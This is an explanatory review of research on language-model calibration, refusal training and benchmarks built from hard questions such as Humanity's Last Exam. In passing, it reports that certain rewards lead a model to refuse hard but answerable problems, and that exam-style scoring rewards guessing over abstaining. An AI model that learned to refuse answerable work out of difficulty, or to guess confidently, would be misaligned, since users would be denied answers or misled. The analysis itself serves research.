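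Replacing a tenth of the problems mostly restored refusal in the three larger models, even on factual questions that were nothing like the training problems. It also somewhat reduced accuracy on answerable problems, most clearly on those from the AMC competition.

The new reward can favor refusing a hard problem that has an answer. Suppose the model assigns probability q to a problem being unanswerable, and would solve it with probability a if it is answerable. Refusing earns an average reward of q, and answering earns (1 − q) × a. At q = 0.1, refusing is better whenever a is below about 11%. The model may therefore learn to treat difficulty as a reason to refuse. Errors in the training data would add to this effect. When Shi and colleagues reviewed a sample of the problems o3-mini had altered, about 13% failed their check.

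This can't explain all of the lost accuracy. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B lost the most on the AMC problems, ten points, although it barely learned to refuse unanswerable word problems. Some of the losses may be due to chance, since that set has only 40 problems.

Recognizing that a question has no answer is also different from recognizing that one doesn't know the answer. Wang, Yang and colleagues reused some of the unanswerable problems but also trained their models on trivia questions. They gave a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.1 for a refusal and 0 for a wrong answer, so refusing gives a higher expected reward when the chance of being right is below 10%. On TriviaQA, Qwen3-4B's wrong answers fell from 65.9% to 28.9%, while its right answers rose from 33.7% to 45.4%. On SimpleQA, its wrong answers fell from 70.6% to 13.0% and its right answers from 2.7% to 1.8%.

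In a further experiment, half of the training prompts told the model to say "I don't know" when a question was unanswerable, and the other half omitted this instruction. When the researchers removed the instruction from every test prompt, the model's score on unanswerable questions fell to zero, so the training had taught it to refuse only when the prompt included the instruction.

This may be because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model already tries. If the model never refused during training unless the prompt suggested it, all its attempts at an unanswerable question without the instruction received zero reward, and GRPO had nothing to reinforce. Adding some training examples in which the model refuses without the instruction would test this explanation. Wang, Yang and colleagues instead recommend putting the instruction in the system prompt, the text that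 a developer places before every conversation.

### Does this training make models overconfident?

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that overconfidence follows from the 0/1 reward itself. The average reward on a question equals the total probability the model gives to correct responses. They conclude from this that an ideal model would put all its probability on a single correct response, and that this certainty would carry over to similar questions where the response is wrong.

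The conclusion is too strong. The reward allows the collapse onto one response but doesn't require it, because a model that divides its probability among several correct responses earns the same reward. Certainty is also appropriate for a question the model always solves, so the argument depends on how far that certainty extends to other questions, which only experiments can show.

Ma and colleagues also argue that improving an overconfident model's accuracy works against calibrating it. Right responses tend to come with higher confidence, so making them more common raises average confidence. But their calculation holds accuracy fixed while confidence rises. Suppose a model reports 95% confidence when it is right and 85% when it is wrong, and is right 40% of the time. Its average confidence is 89%, which is 49 points too high. If training raises accuracy to 60% and those two confidence levels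 stay the same, average confidence rises to 91%, which is only 31 points too high.

Their own results are mixed. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and tested it on five sets of competition mathematics problems, measuring its confidence by either the probability of its whole response or the confidence it stated.

| | Response probability: before | Response probability: after | Stated confidence: before | Stated confidence: after |
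|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.0% | 60.4% | 46.4% | 57.4% |
| ECE (calibration error) | 0.311 | 0.248 | 0.435 | 0.372 |
| Overconfidence score | 0.312 | 0.362 | 0.426 | 0.363 |
| AUROC (discrimination) | 0.796 | 0.749 | 0.609 | 0.532 |

The overconfidence score counts only the bins in which confidence exceeds accuracy. It rose for response probabilities but fell for stated confidence, and overall calibration improved for both. The score is also hard to interpret because several reported values are larger than the ECE, which is impossible under the formula Ma and colleagues give, so they must have calculated it differently.

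The loss of discrimination is clearer and matters more to users. After training, the model's stated confidence was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, and rescaling it can't fix that.

Ma and colleagues propose training reasoning and confidence separately. The model writes its reasoning and answer, followed by a confidence figure. A reward for correctness adjusts only the reasoning and answer, and a calibration reward adjusts only the figure. This reduced the ECE of stated confidence to 0.128, with accuracy close to that of ordinary GRPO.

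### The starting point in confidence training

The share of successes in a training set matters most when a model learns confidence directly from examples of right and wrong answers. If developers balance such a set so that half of the answers are right, the best confidence the model can learn to give when it can't tell whether an answer is right is 50%. In one variant of R-Tuning, Zhang and colleagues asked every question ten times and labelled the half of the questions with the most varied answers "unsure". Half of the labels are therefore "unsure" whether the model knows most of the answers or almost none.

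The same odds calculation that gives the right response to a "hard" label also gives the correction. Writing logit p for the natural logarithm of the odds p / (1 − p),

logit p′ = logit p + logit(deployment rate) − logit(training rate)

where p is the confidence the model learned to give, p′ is the corrected confidence, and the two rates are the shares of questions answered correctly in use and in training. Suppose a model trained on a balanced set reports 0.70, and users ask questions of which it answers 90% correctly. Then

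logit p′ = 0.85 + 2.20 − 0 = 3.05

which gives p′ ≈ 0.95. In odds, 0.70 is 7 to 3, and multiplying by 9 gives 21 to 1. If the model answered only 20% of users' questions correctly, the same 0.70 should become 0.37. The correction leaves AUROC unchanged.

The formula assumes that right answers look the same in training as in use, and that wrong answers do too. Choosing right and wrong answers at random in equal numbers satisfies this condition, but filtering questions by difficulty breaks it. Dropping every question the model always solves removes its easiest successes, and those questions may be most of what users ask. No single constant can correct for kinds of questions that training never included.

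Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, sampled a model's answers to each question several times rather than relying on a single right-or-wrong label. They measured consistency as the share of answers that matched the most common one, then trained the model to state a confidence equal to the accuracy of answers at that level of consistency. Selecting equal numbers of right and wrong answers before calculating these targets would distort them, but including equal numbers of questions from each consistency level wouldn't, because each target is the accuracy at its own level.

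On new questions from the training subjects, this training reduced GPT-4.1-mini's ECE by 0.57 on average and raised its AUROC by 0.17, while accuracy stayed the same. When Steyvers and colleagues trained the model to report raw consistency instead, AUROC was about the same but ECE was 0.27 higher, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time. The training target therefore changed the level of confidence but had little effect on how well confidence ranked the answers.

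The level of confidence transferred less well to new subjects. On TruthfulQA, AUROC improved from 0.67 to 0.73, but ECE worsened from 0.10 to 0.18. A different success rate could produce this pattern, although Steyvers and colleagues didn't test whether the base-rate correction would fix the calibration error.

### When all the training questions are easy

As models improve, developers may run out of questions that have known answers but that a model still gets wrong. Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026), in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, simulated this shortage with probes that predict whether a model is right. They trained the probes on 1,000 questions that their three models answered with over 90% accuracy, then tested the probes on much harder questions.

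The most extreme case was GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where Llama-3.1-8B got 24.7% right. A probe that read the model's activations before it answered overestimated its chance of being right by about 73 percentage points on average. The probe's training data contained hardly any wrong answers, so it predicted success on almost every question.

To create some uncertainty, Hager and colleagues impaired the model. They either switched off random parts of its attention layers (*dropout*) or trained it to do worse on the easy questions (*unlearning*). They trained a probe on the impaired model and applied it to the original, so the original's answers didn't change. In the GPQA example, dropout reduced the ECE from 0.728 to 0.275. Of 12 combinations of model, test set and probe, dropout improved the Brier score in 11 and unlearning improved it in 10.

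Most of the gain came from lower confidence overall. AUROC fell in half of the 12 dropout cases and improved in only four of the unlearning cases. Only four of the 12 dropout probes had a better Brier score than always predicting 50%. On another set of easy questions, dropout made calibration worse in five of six cases. Artificial uncertainty thus acts much like a change in the starting point. Unlike the base-rate correction, though, a developer can use it with only easy data, without knowing the success rate on hard questions.

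Hager and colleagues tested only probes, so their results don't show that a model trained on easy questions would state higher confidence in its own words.

### How reliable the difficulty labels are

All these methods depend on how often a model solves each question, which developers usually estimate from a few attempts. If a model solves a question 5% of the time, it has a 66% chance of failing all of its first eight attempts, and a filter would then treat the question as unsolvable.

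Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, measured how much this matters for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on 1,023 mathematics problems. They labelled a problem hard if the model solved it at most 10% of the time. To compare two rounds of labelling, they divided the number of problems labelled hard in both rounds by the number labelled hard in at least one.

| Attempts per problem | Expected agreement |
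|---|---|
| 8 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.73 |
| 40 | 0.80 |
| 242 | 0.90 |
| 2,111 | 0.95 |

An agreement of 0.63 means that two hard sets of equal size share about 77% of their members. The figures come from a statistical model fitted to 128 attempts per problem, so the last two rows are extrapolations. Chakma and colleagues checked the statistical model by predicting the agreement at 40 and 64 attempts before measuring it, and both measurements fell within the predicted ranges. The figures depend on how many problems lie near the 10% line, so another language model or problem set would need its own estimate.

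Most of the disagreement between models from separate training runs came from the limited number of attempts per problem. With 32 attempts, two tests of the same model agreed at 0.80, compared with 0.75 for models from separate runs.

Combining labels from several runs can make the selection of problems worse. Chakma and colleagues re-examined a published rule for finding "unlearnable" problems, which dropped any problem on which the model had earned no reward in at least one run. With five runs, the rule selected 74 problems. It selected 228 when they changed it to drop only problems with no reward in all five. The model later solved 116 of the 218 problems that the original rule had dropped for lack of reward, each at least once in 128 attempts. During training, the model improved even on the "unlearnable" problems, at about a third of the rate for those considered learnable.

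### Filtered and unfiltered sets compared

Chakma and colleagues also ran one of the few direct comparisons of difficulty filters with random removal. One filter removed about 5% of the usable training signal and another nearly 28%. For each filter, they trained five models and compared them with models trained after removing the same number of problems at random. Accuracy on new problems differed by less than one percentage point. The experiment, which measured only accuracy, was too small to detect differences of that size, so it doesn't show that filtering has no effect.

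The evidence about refusal is more direct. Zhu and colleagues compared ways of selecting questions for refusal tuning, and Shi and colleagues compared training sets with and without unanswerable problems. In both studies, the composition of the training set clearly changed how often models declined to answer. But Shi and colleagues selected problems by whether they had an answer, not by difficulty, and in both studies the training answers or rewards also differed. Neither study therefore isolates the effect of question difficulty.

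The effect of difficulty filtering on stated confidence after reinforcement learning is still an inference, because Ma and colleagues compared training methods rather than sets of questions. Researchers could test it by adapting the experiment on students. They could train copies of one model on equally large sets of easy, moderate, hard and randomly chosen problems, then ask each copy for its confidence on the same new questions. Each copy would also rate the same fixed answers as well as its own, to separate lower confidence from lower ability. If the argument about GRPO is right, the choice of problems should affect confidence only a little when the reward depends only on correctness, and much more when the training also rewards accurate confidence.

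## Evaluations built from hard questions

Models now answer nearly every question correctly on many older tests, so the builders of new ones look for questions that current models get wrong. Confidence on these tests is hard to interpret for two reasons. If the prompt tells the model that the questions are hard, its confidence and its willingness to answer may change. Selecting questions because models failed them also changes measured calibration, even when the model sees no cue about difficulty.

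### Keeping the questions that models fail

Selection alone can make a perfectly calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose such a model answers 500 questions with confidence 0.9 and 500 with confidence 0.5. It gets 50 of the first group wrong and 250 of the second. If a test builder keeps only those 300 errors, the model scores zero on the new test, with an average confidence of

(50 × 0.9 + 250 × 0.5) / 300 = 0.57

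The model now looks 57 points overconfident, although none of its answers or confidence values changed.

Evaluation builders usually screen questions with other models, in which case the size of the gap depends on how much the models' errors overlap. The table shows the results of applying different filters to the same 1,000 questions.

| Questions the builder keeps | Number | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap in points | AUROC |
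|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.74 |
| The model's own errors | 300 | 57% | 0% | 57 | none |
| Failures of a screening model that fails 80% of what this model gets wrong and 20% of what it gets right | 380 | 64% | 37% | 27 | 0.74 |
| The same, with 60% and 40% | 460 | 68% | 61% | 7 | 0.74 |
| Failures of a screening model that fails 10% of the 0.9 group and 50% of the 0.5 group, whether or not this model is right | 300 | 57% | 57% | 0 | 0.61 |

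The last filter keeps as many questions as the model's own errors, with the same average confidence, but the model stays perfectly calibrated. Somani, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Funnel*, prove the general rule. A calibrated score stays calibrated after selection if the selection uses no information about the outcome beyond the score itself. Otherwise, at each level of confidence p,

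average of (y − p) among kept items = Cov(y − p, kept) / P(kept)

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and "kept" is 1 for a kept item and 0 for a dropped one. Their data come from online advertising, where a filter between a relevance model and an auction raised the ECE from under 0.02 to about 0.08 without any change to the model. The algebra applies equally to exam questions. Another model's failure is extra information about the outcome, because it can reveal a difficulty that the tested model didn't notice.

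Filtering affects discrimination, measured by AUROC, differently from calibration. The two middle filters keep a random share of the right answers and a random share of the wrong ones, so calibration gets worse but AUROC stays the same. The last filter preserves calibration but lowers AUROC, because it removes most of the questions the model was sure about. Real filters probably have some of both effects.

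### Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known test of this kind is Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released in January 2025. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions and competed for $500,000 in prizes. According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a short-answer question went on to human review only if several leading models failed it, and a multiple-choice question only if the models did no better than chance. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions passed this screening. Reviewers with graduate degrees then reduced these to 2,700 public questions and a private set, and later corrections left 2,500 public questions.

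At launch, models got under 10% right and had calibration errors above 80%. The calibration errors are root-mean-square values, which square the gap in each bin before averaging, giving large gaps more weight. Scale AI called the result strong evidence of confabulation. But for models that took part in the screening, accuracy near zero follows from the rules for admitting questions. The launch figures also leave out how confident the models were on the 57,000 or so submissions that didn't pass, many of which they presumably got right.

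Still, a rough count suggests that selection can't be the whole explanation. A calibration error of 80% at 5% accuracy implies a stated confidence of about 85%. A calibrated model makes 15 errors in every 100 answers at 85% confidence, so it would need about 87,000 questions to produce 13,000 errors, more than were submitted. This assumes that the reviewers didn't prefer questions on which the models were especially confident. Scale AI's August 2025 leaderboard also lists two models with nearly equal accuracy, 20.3% and 21.6%, but calibration errors of 34% and 72%. Both answered the same questions, so much of that difference probably comes from the models.

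#### Wrong answer keys

Selecting questions that models fail also selects questions with wrong answer keys, since a model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong. If 5% of the 70,000 submissions had wrong keys and all of those passed the screen, they would make up 3,500 of the 13,000 questions that passed, or 27%, and the reviewers would have to catch them. The Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* reports that the research organization FutureHouse estimated in July 2025 that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. The exam's team partly replicated this finding.

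In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions. They accepted 668 as they stood, revised 1,143, and couldn't settle the remaining 689. The table shows text-only results for four of the models they tested, before and after the revisions. The last two columns cover only questions whose wording or answer they changed.

| | All: accuracy | All: calibration error | Changed questions: accuracy | Changed questions: calibration error |
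|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% → 46.8% | 40% → 32% | 20.0% → 50.2% | 59% → 27% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% → 43.3% | 45% → 36% | 14.4% → 52.5% | 63% → 28% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% → 48.2% | 56% → 49% | 19.0% → 48.9% | 74% → 45% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% → 36.4% | 56% → 46% | 7.9% → 47.5% | 70% → 28% |

On the changed questions, more than half of the apparent miscalibration disappeared in three of the four models. Over the whole exam, the errors fell by only seven to ten points, so most of the overconfidence remained. These gains may be somewhat overstated, because Zhai and colleagues used models' answers to help find flawed questions and suggest repairs, although experts made the final decisions. Looking for mistakes where models disagree with the answer key tends to find corrections that help the models, which reverses the bias in the original selection of questions.

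#### Recent results

Accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam has risen a great deal since its launch. On Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard*, which covers the 2,158 questions without images, Claude Fable 5 leads with 55.5%. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the exam in its main index with HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions.

Evaluators report calibration less often. The Wikipedia article gives Scale AI's figures from 18 February 2026. The last column below adds, for comparison, the calibration error of a model with the same accuracy that always states 100% confidence.

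| | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always 100% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46% | 66% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49% | 68% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67% | 76% |
| GLM 4.5 | 8.3% | 79% | 92% |
| Nova Pro | 4.4% | 80% | 96% |

Gemini's error is 29 points lower than GLM 4.5's, but the error that constant certainty would produce is 38 points lower. Gemini's lower error therefore comes from getting more questions right, and its stated confidence was hardly better calibrated than constant certainty. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Pro did much better by this comparison, despite lower accuracy.

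A refusal on this exam may have nothing to do with uncertainty, because Claude Fable 5's safeguards block some biology, chemistry and cybersecurity requests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the model refused 9% of the questions. The leaderboard score of 55.5% includes answers from Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that answered questions the safeguards blocked.

### The hard-easy effect

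Even without screening, people and models tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff described this hard-easy effect in people in 1977. Part of the effect can be a statistical artefact called regression to the mean rather than a flaw in judgement.

Suppose a model answers 90% of the easy questions on a test correctly and 50% of the hard ones, and the test has equal numbers of each. If the model can't tell them apart, its best option is to state 70% confidence on every question. It is then perfectly calibrated on the whole test, but 20 points underconfident on the easy half and 20 points overconfident on the hard half. If it can sometimes tell them apart, the gaps shrink but don't disappear, because its confidence reflects only the differences in difficulty that it notices.

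*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* reports a preregistered study of eleven models from 2024 and 2025. Their confidence averaged 88% and their accuracy 79%. The models were overconfident on logic problems from a law school admission test, where they got 58.6% right. All but the smallest were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension. The comparison between question sets wasn't preregistered, and the sets also differ in subject, format and length.

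The researchers therefore built LifeEval, a task in which only difficulty varies. The model learns a person's sex and an age the person has already reached, and guesses the age at death. It also states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the actual probability for any guess k and radius r:

P = Σ Sᵢ × qᵢ, for every age i from k − r to k + r

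Here Sᵢ is the chance that the person lives to age i, and qᵢ is the chance of dying at that age after reaching it. With a radius of one year, the models averaged 34.2% confidence, and the actual probability of being right was 9.6%. With a radius of 20 years, they averaged 80.5%, and the actual probability was 92.0%. Confidence rose by 46 points, much less than the 82-point rise in the actual probability.

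Regression to the mean is a weaker explanation here, because the prompt states the radius. A model that used this information properly would show no hard-easy effect on LifeEval, and some models came close. In the next table, the slope is how much overconfidence grows with difficulty. It is about 0 if confidence fully adjusts to difficulty and about 1 if it doesn't adjust at all.

| | Average confidence | Average chance of being right | Slope |
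|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.2% | 54.4% | 0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.8% | 54.0% | 0.33 |
| All five reasoning models | 53.5% | 54.2% | 0.17 |
| GPT-4o | 59.8% | 54.5% | 0.60 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 79.8% | 53.0% | 1.00 |
| All six other models | 66.5% | 52.8% | 0.73 |

The reasoning models guessed about as well as the others but adjusted their confidence much better. They may have worked out the probabilities step by step or remembered the public life tables. Either would help less on an exam question whose difficulty isn't visible, so these slopes don't show that reasoning models are free of the effect elsewhere. The researchers departed from their plan by scoring each guess with its actual probability of being right instead of marking it right or wrong, which mainly removes noise.

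Xu and colleagues, who ran the role experiments described earlier, found that the three 2024 models they tested were less sensitive to difficulty than people are. This fits the steep slopes of the older models on LifeEval, but low sensitivity needn't produce the same pattern. A model that states 95% for everything will be badly overconfident on hard questions and about right on easy ones, so it won't show the effect's underconfidence on easy questions.

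### Telling the model that the test is hard

Scale AI says it prompts models for a final answer and a confidence estimate on Humanity's Last Exam, and its description mentions no warning about difficulty. Cues in the prompt therefore probably contributed little to the calibration errors above. A preamble such as "These questions come from an extremely challenging exam" would be a cue, and how much it should matter depends on how the builders chose the questions.

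With the screening model that fails 80% of the questions the tested model gets wrong and 20% of those it gets right, a question's presence on the test has a likelihood ratio of 20/80. It should therefore cut the tested model's odds of being right to a quarter of what they were. Confidence of 0.9 becomes 0.69, and 0.5 becomes 0.2. These values match the results: the model gets 90 of the 130 remaining 0.9 questions right and 50 of the 250 remaining 0.5 questions. A model that knew the selection rule could be perfectly calibrated on the screened test. A model could also make this adjustment when it sees a famous exam's name, if it has read how the exam's builders chose the questions. On unscreened questions, the same adjustment would make the model underconfident.

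An experiment on preambles should therefore use both screened and unscreened questions, each with the preamble and with a neutral sentence in its place. If the preamble improves calibration on one set and worsens it on the other, the model is responding to it as it should respond to evidence.

Cautionary instructions have clearer effects, as with the warning that roughly doubled GPT-4o's abstention on SimpleQA. In *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave five open models SimpleQA questions under four system prompts that encouraged refusal to different degrees. Between the least and most cautious runs, measured relative to each score's average, the refusal rate rose by nearly 100%, the share of all questions answered correctly fell by 80%, and accuracy on attempted questions rose by 49%. Changing the instruction for one model, or choosing a different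 score, could therefore reverse the ranking of two models.

### A two-pass measure of refusal

Pan and colleagues designed a score, the Refusal Index, to measure how well a model chooses which questions to refuse, regardless of how many it refuses. It estimates the rank correlation between a question's chance of refusal and its chance of a wrong answer. The index is 0 if refusals are unrelated to errors and 1 if the model is always more likely to refuse the questions it is more likely to get wrong. Calculating it takes four steps:

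1. Ask every question and allow the model to refuse.
2. Ask the refused questions again, with a prompt that requires an answer.
3. Count the questions in four groups: refused or attempted, and right or wrong once the model has answered.
4. Assume that every question has two hidden scores, one for refusal and one for error, which follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. Find the ρ that makes the four counts most probable, and convert it into a rank correlation:

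Refusal Index = (6/π) × arcsin(ρ/2)

In the earlier example, the model would get 60 of 100 questions right. Without the cue, it declined 12 of those 60 and 24 of the 40 it would get wrong, which gives an index of 0.59. With the cue, it declined 24 and 32, which gives an index of 0.58. The index shows that the cue hardly changed how well the model chose which questions to decline, though it made the model more reluctant to answer. If the model had instead declined 24 from each group, the index would have fallen to 0.29.

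In the experiment with four system prompts, the index was steadier than the usual scores. It changed by only 7% of its average between the least and most cautious runs, but in that figure rises in some models offset falls in others. The average size of the change, ignoring direction, was 18%, and it reached 42% in Gemma-3-12B. So caution mostly moved the threshold, with one possible exception in five models.

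The index also agreed well with a method that takes more compute, in which Pan and colleagues asked each question 100 times to estimate the chance of refusal. Across 16 models, accuracy explained only about 24% of the variation in the index, so a more accurate model isn't necessarily better at identifying the questions it would get wrong.

The method is awkward to use on tests built from hard questions. If a model gets almost everything wrong or refuses almost nothing, one of the four groups is nearly empty and the estimate becomes unreliable. The required answers may also be worse than the model's best if the second prompt encourages careless guessing.

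Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions and gives more right answers and more wrong ones. A lower answering threshold would produce this pattern even if both models could answer the same questions correctly. A second pass, in which both models had to answer the questions they had declined, would show whether one could answer more questions correctly than the other.

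### What to report

Most tests use the same scoring as the reinforcement learning described earlier, so a wrong guess scores no lower than an abstention. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this keeps models behaving as if they were always taking an exam. Hard tests make the problem worse because they contain more questions that a model has only a small chance of answering correctly. If a model has a 10% chance on each of 100 questions and always guesses, it will on average get ten right and 90 wrong, and an accuracy ranking will place it above a model with the same knowledge that abstains. Evaluators should therefore count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, and should not count safety refusals as abstentions. Artificial Analysis partly does this in its index, where one factual test contributes 10% for accuracy and 5% for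 avoiding false answers.

A report on a cue's effect should compare results on the same questions under neutral and cued prompts, including accuracy when the model must answer. It should also measure how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, with a margin of error. On a 200-question test with 5% accuracy, one such measure, AUROC, is imprecise because there are only ten right answers.

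A test's mix of easy and hard questions can also decide its result. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) estimated the difficulty of every question on 25 popular tests from the results of many models. On ten of the tests, the questions were far from evenly spread between easy and hard, though an even spread isn't necessarily the right one. If LifeEval had only one-year questions, the models would look 25 points overconfident, and if it had only 20-year questions, they would look 11 points underconfident. With about one-third one-year questions and two-thirds 20-year questions, they would look well calibrated on average.

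Finally, the report should specify which models screened the questions, what counted as failure, and how many candidate questions the builders dropped. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tests grammar and translation in 30 languages. Linguists wrote the grammar items and selected those that were hard for leading models, and most models scored near chance on them. Burkert and colleagues conclude that models translate much better than they judge grammar, but choosing the hardest grammar items must account for some of that gap.

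Builders can also measure how much their filter distorts calibration by testing models on a random sample of the questions it removed. In the opening example, the builder kept the model's 300 errors and dropped 700 right answers. Testing 70 of those 700 and counting each one ten times would recover the model's calibration on the full set, with average confidence and accuracy both close to 70%.

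## Asking for confidence in ways that resist the cue

To help someone decide whether to trust an answer, a method of asking for confidence should produce a value that changes when the prompt adds evidence about whether the model will succeed, and stays steady when only an uninformative label changes. Steadiness alone isn't enough, because a model that always states 70% is unaffected by "hard" labels, but its AUROC is 0.5, and it would still state 70% after a user supplied an article containing the answer.

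Researchers designed most of the available methods to reduce overconfidence and apparently haven't tested them with difficulty labels, so we mostly have to infer how well the methods would resist a cue from how they work.

### Asking before the model answers

In their role experiments, Xu and colleagues used answer-free confidence estimation, which asks a model how many of ten questions it can answer correctly and collects the answers in a separate prompt. The idea is that producing an answer makes a model too sure of it.

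Xu and colleagues compared this with two other prompts. One asks for an answer and a confidence score together. The other, a quiz prompt, has the model answer ten questions and then estimate how many it got right. The table shows the average expected calibration error (ECE) over nine sets of science questions, and over just the two easiest, high-school and college biology.

| | Answer and confidence together | Quiz of ten, then count | Count before answering |
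|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B, all nine | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, all nine | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, all nine | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3-70B, two easiest | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, two easiest | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, two easiest | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The quiz is the fairest comparison because it also asks for a count out of ten. Separating the count from the answers clearly helped overall, although the gain for GPT-4o was 43% over the usual method, not the 58% that Xu and colleagues report. But on the easiest sets, separating them made Llama and Claude much worse. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from a general drop in confidence, which helps when a model is overconfident and hurts when it isn't. Only GPT-4o's confidence became noticeably more sensitive to how hard the questions were.

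One number for ten questions also can't show a user which answers to check. The separation removes only the influence of the model's own answer. Other wording can still change the predictions, as the expert and layman roles did when Xu and colleagues used this same method.

### Comparing rival answers

A model that knows little about a topic may accept almost any claim about it. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, give the example of a model that has no information about a person named Kang Ji-hwan. It might state 60% confidence that Kang was born in 1980 and, in another conversation, 60% that Kang was born in 1990. They call this *suggestibility*, and their method, distractor-normalized coherence (DINCO), tries to cancel it:

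1. The model answers the question and produces several rival answers.
2. In separate prompts, it states its confidence in each one. If it saw them all together, it could make the numbers add up to 100% by simple arithmetic.
3. A small language classifier gives each rival a weight w between 0 and 1, which is low if the rival repeats another one or doesn't contradict the main answer.
4. The confidence in the main answer is divided by the weighted total, unless the total is below 1:

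normalized confidence = f(answer) / max(1, f(answer) + Σ w × f(rival))

5. DINCO averages the result with the share of freshly sampled answers that agree with the main one.

DINCO cancels a cue that changes every stated confidence by the same factor, but only while the total stays at 1 or above. Suppose the model states 0.6 for 1980, 0.6 for 1990 and 0.3 for 1985, and both rivals have full weight. The total is 1.5, so the normalized confidence in 1980 is 0.6 / 1.5, or 0.4. If a "hard" label cuts all three values by a third, to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the total is 1 and the result is still 0.4. If the label halves the original values instead, the total falls to 0.75, DINCO no longer divides by it, and the result drops to 0.3.

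Wang and Stengel-Eskin first checked whether models are more suggestible on questions they get wrong. On 1,000 trivia questions, Qwen3-8B's total confidence in ten candidate answers was higher, on average, when it had answered incorrectly. They then tested the full method on several models. The table shows results for two of them on SimpleQA. The baseline is the probability the model gives to "yes" when asked whether its answer is correct.

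| | "Yes" probability | Agreement among ten samples | DINCO | DINCO without token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1: ECE | 0.547 | 0.220 | 0.089 | 0.161 |
| GPT-4.1: AUROC | 0.644 | 0.750 | 0.786 | 0.605 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash: ECE | 0.409 | 0.170 | 0.088 | 0.079 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash: AUROC | 0.617 | 0.748 | 0.762 | 0.697 |

With token probabilities, DINCO improved both calibration and discrimination. Many users of commercial models can't get these probabilities, and without them DINCO ranked answers worse than sampling ten answers and counting how many agree. The division can also only lower confidence, which suits a hard set like SimpleQA but wouldn't help an underconfident model. It doesn't help either when a model is highly confident in a wrong answer, because the model then assigns little confidence to the alternatives.

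### Consulting past results

The methods so far use only the current question. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds a record of the model's own graded attempts at earlier tasks. Each entry contains the task, the model's stated confidence, the outcome, the model's comments on its solution, and a lesson it wrote after learning the grade.

For a new task, the model first produces a solution and states its confidence. A search then finds the 50 entries most similar in task content and stated confidence, and calculates the share that succeeded. The model reads these entries, names any mistake it keeps making, and states a revised confidence. The final value is the average of the success share and the revised confidence. If a model states 90%, succeeded on 30 of the 50 similar tasks (60%), and revises its confidence to 70%, the final value is 65%.

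Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested this method on nine benchmarks with four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The method's AUROC matched or beat that of agreement among ten samples in 23 of 24 comparisons, with much lower ECE, and it required only one generated answer per task. When the models abstained on the 10% of tasks where their confidence was lowest, the success rate on the remaining tasks rose by up to 8.7 percentage points in benchmarks where models act as agents.

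The contractors in the experiment by Barkan and colleagues had at most eight earlier outcomes and had to work out for themselves what those outcomes implied. Here the record holds hundreds or thousands of outcomes, and a program counts them, but someone has to grade all those attempts. A record from another model usually works with slightly worse calibration, but fails where the two models make different errors.

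A record without difficulty labels does little to stop a label from skewing the model's confidence. If a "hard" label lowers the initial confidence from 90% to 70%, the search retrieves tasks on which the model had stated about 70%, and it probably failed more of those than of tasks at 90%. But if the record includes tasks with the same label, and the search can tell them apart, their outcomes show how informative the label is, which none of the other methods can learn from experience. The label would then change the model's confidence only as much as it should, which is very little if the label is uninformative.

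### Stating the threshold

Another approach is to tell the model how confident it must be to answer. Kalai and colleagues propose adding an instruction to each test question to answer only if more than *t* confident, because a right answer scores 1 point, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer loses *t* / (1 − *t*) points. With this penalty as λ, the earlier formula for the answering threshold, λ / (1 + λ), gives *t*, so answering is worthwhile only when the instruction allows it. For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) At 80% confidence, answering gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, and at 70% it loses 0.2.

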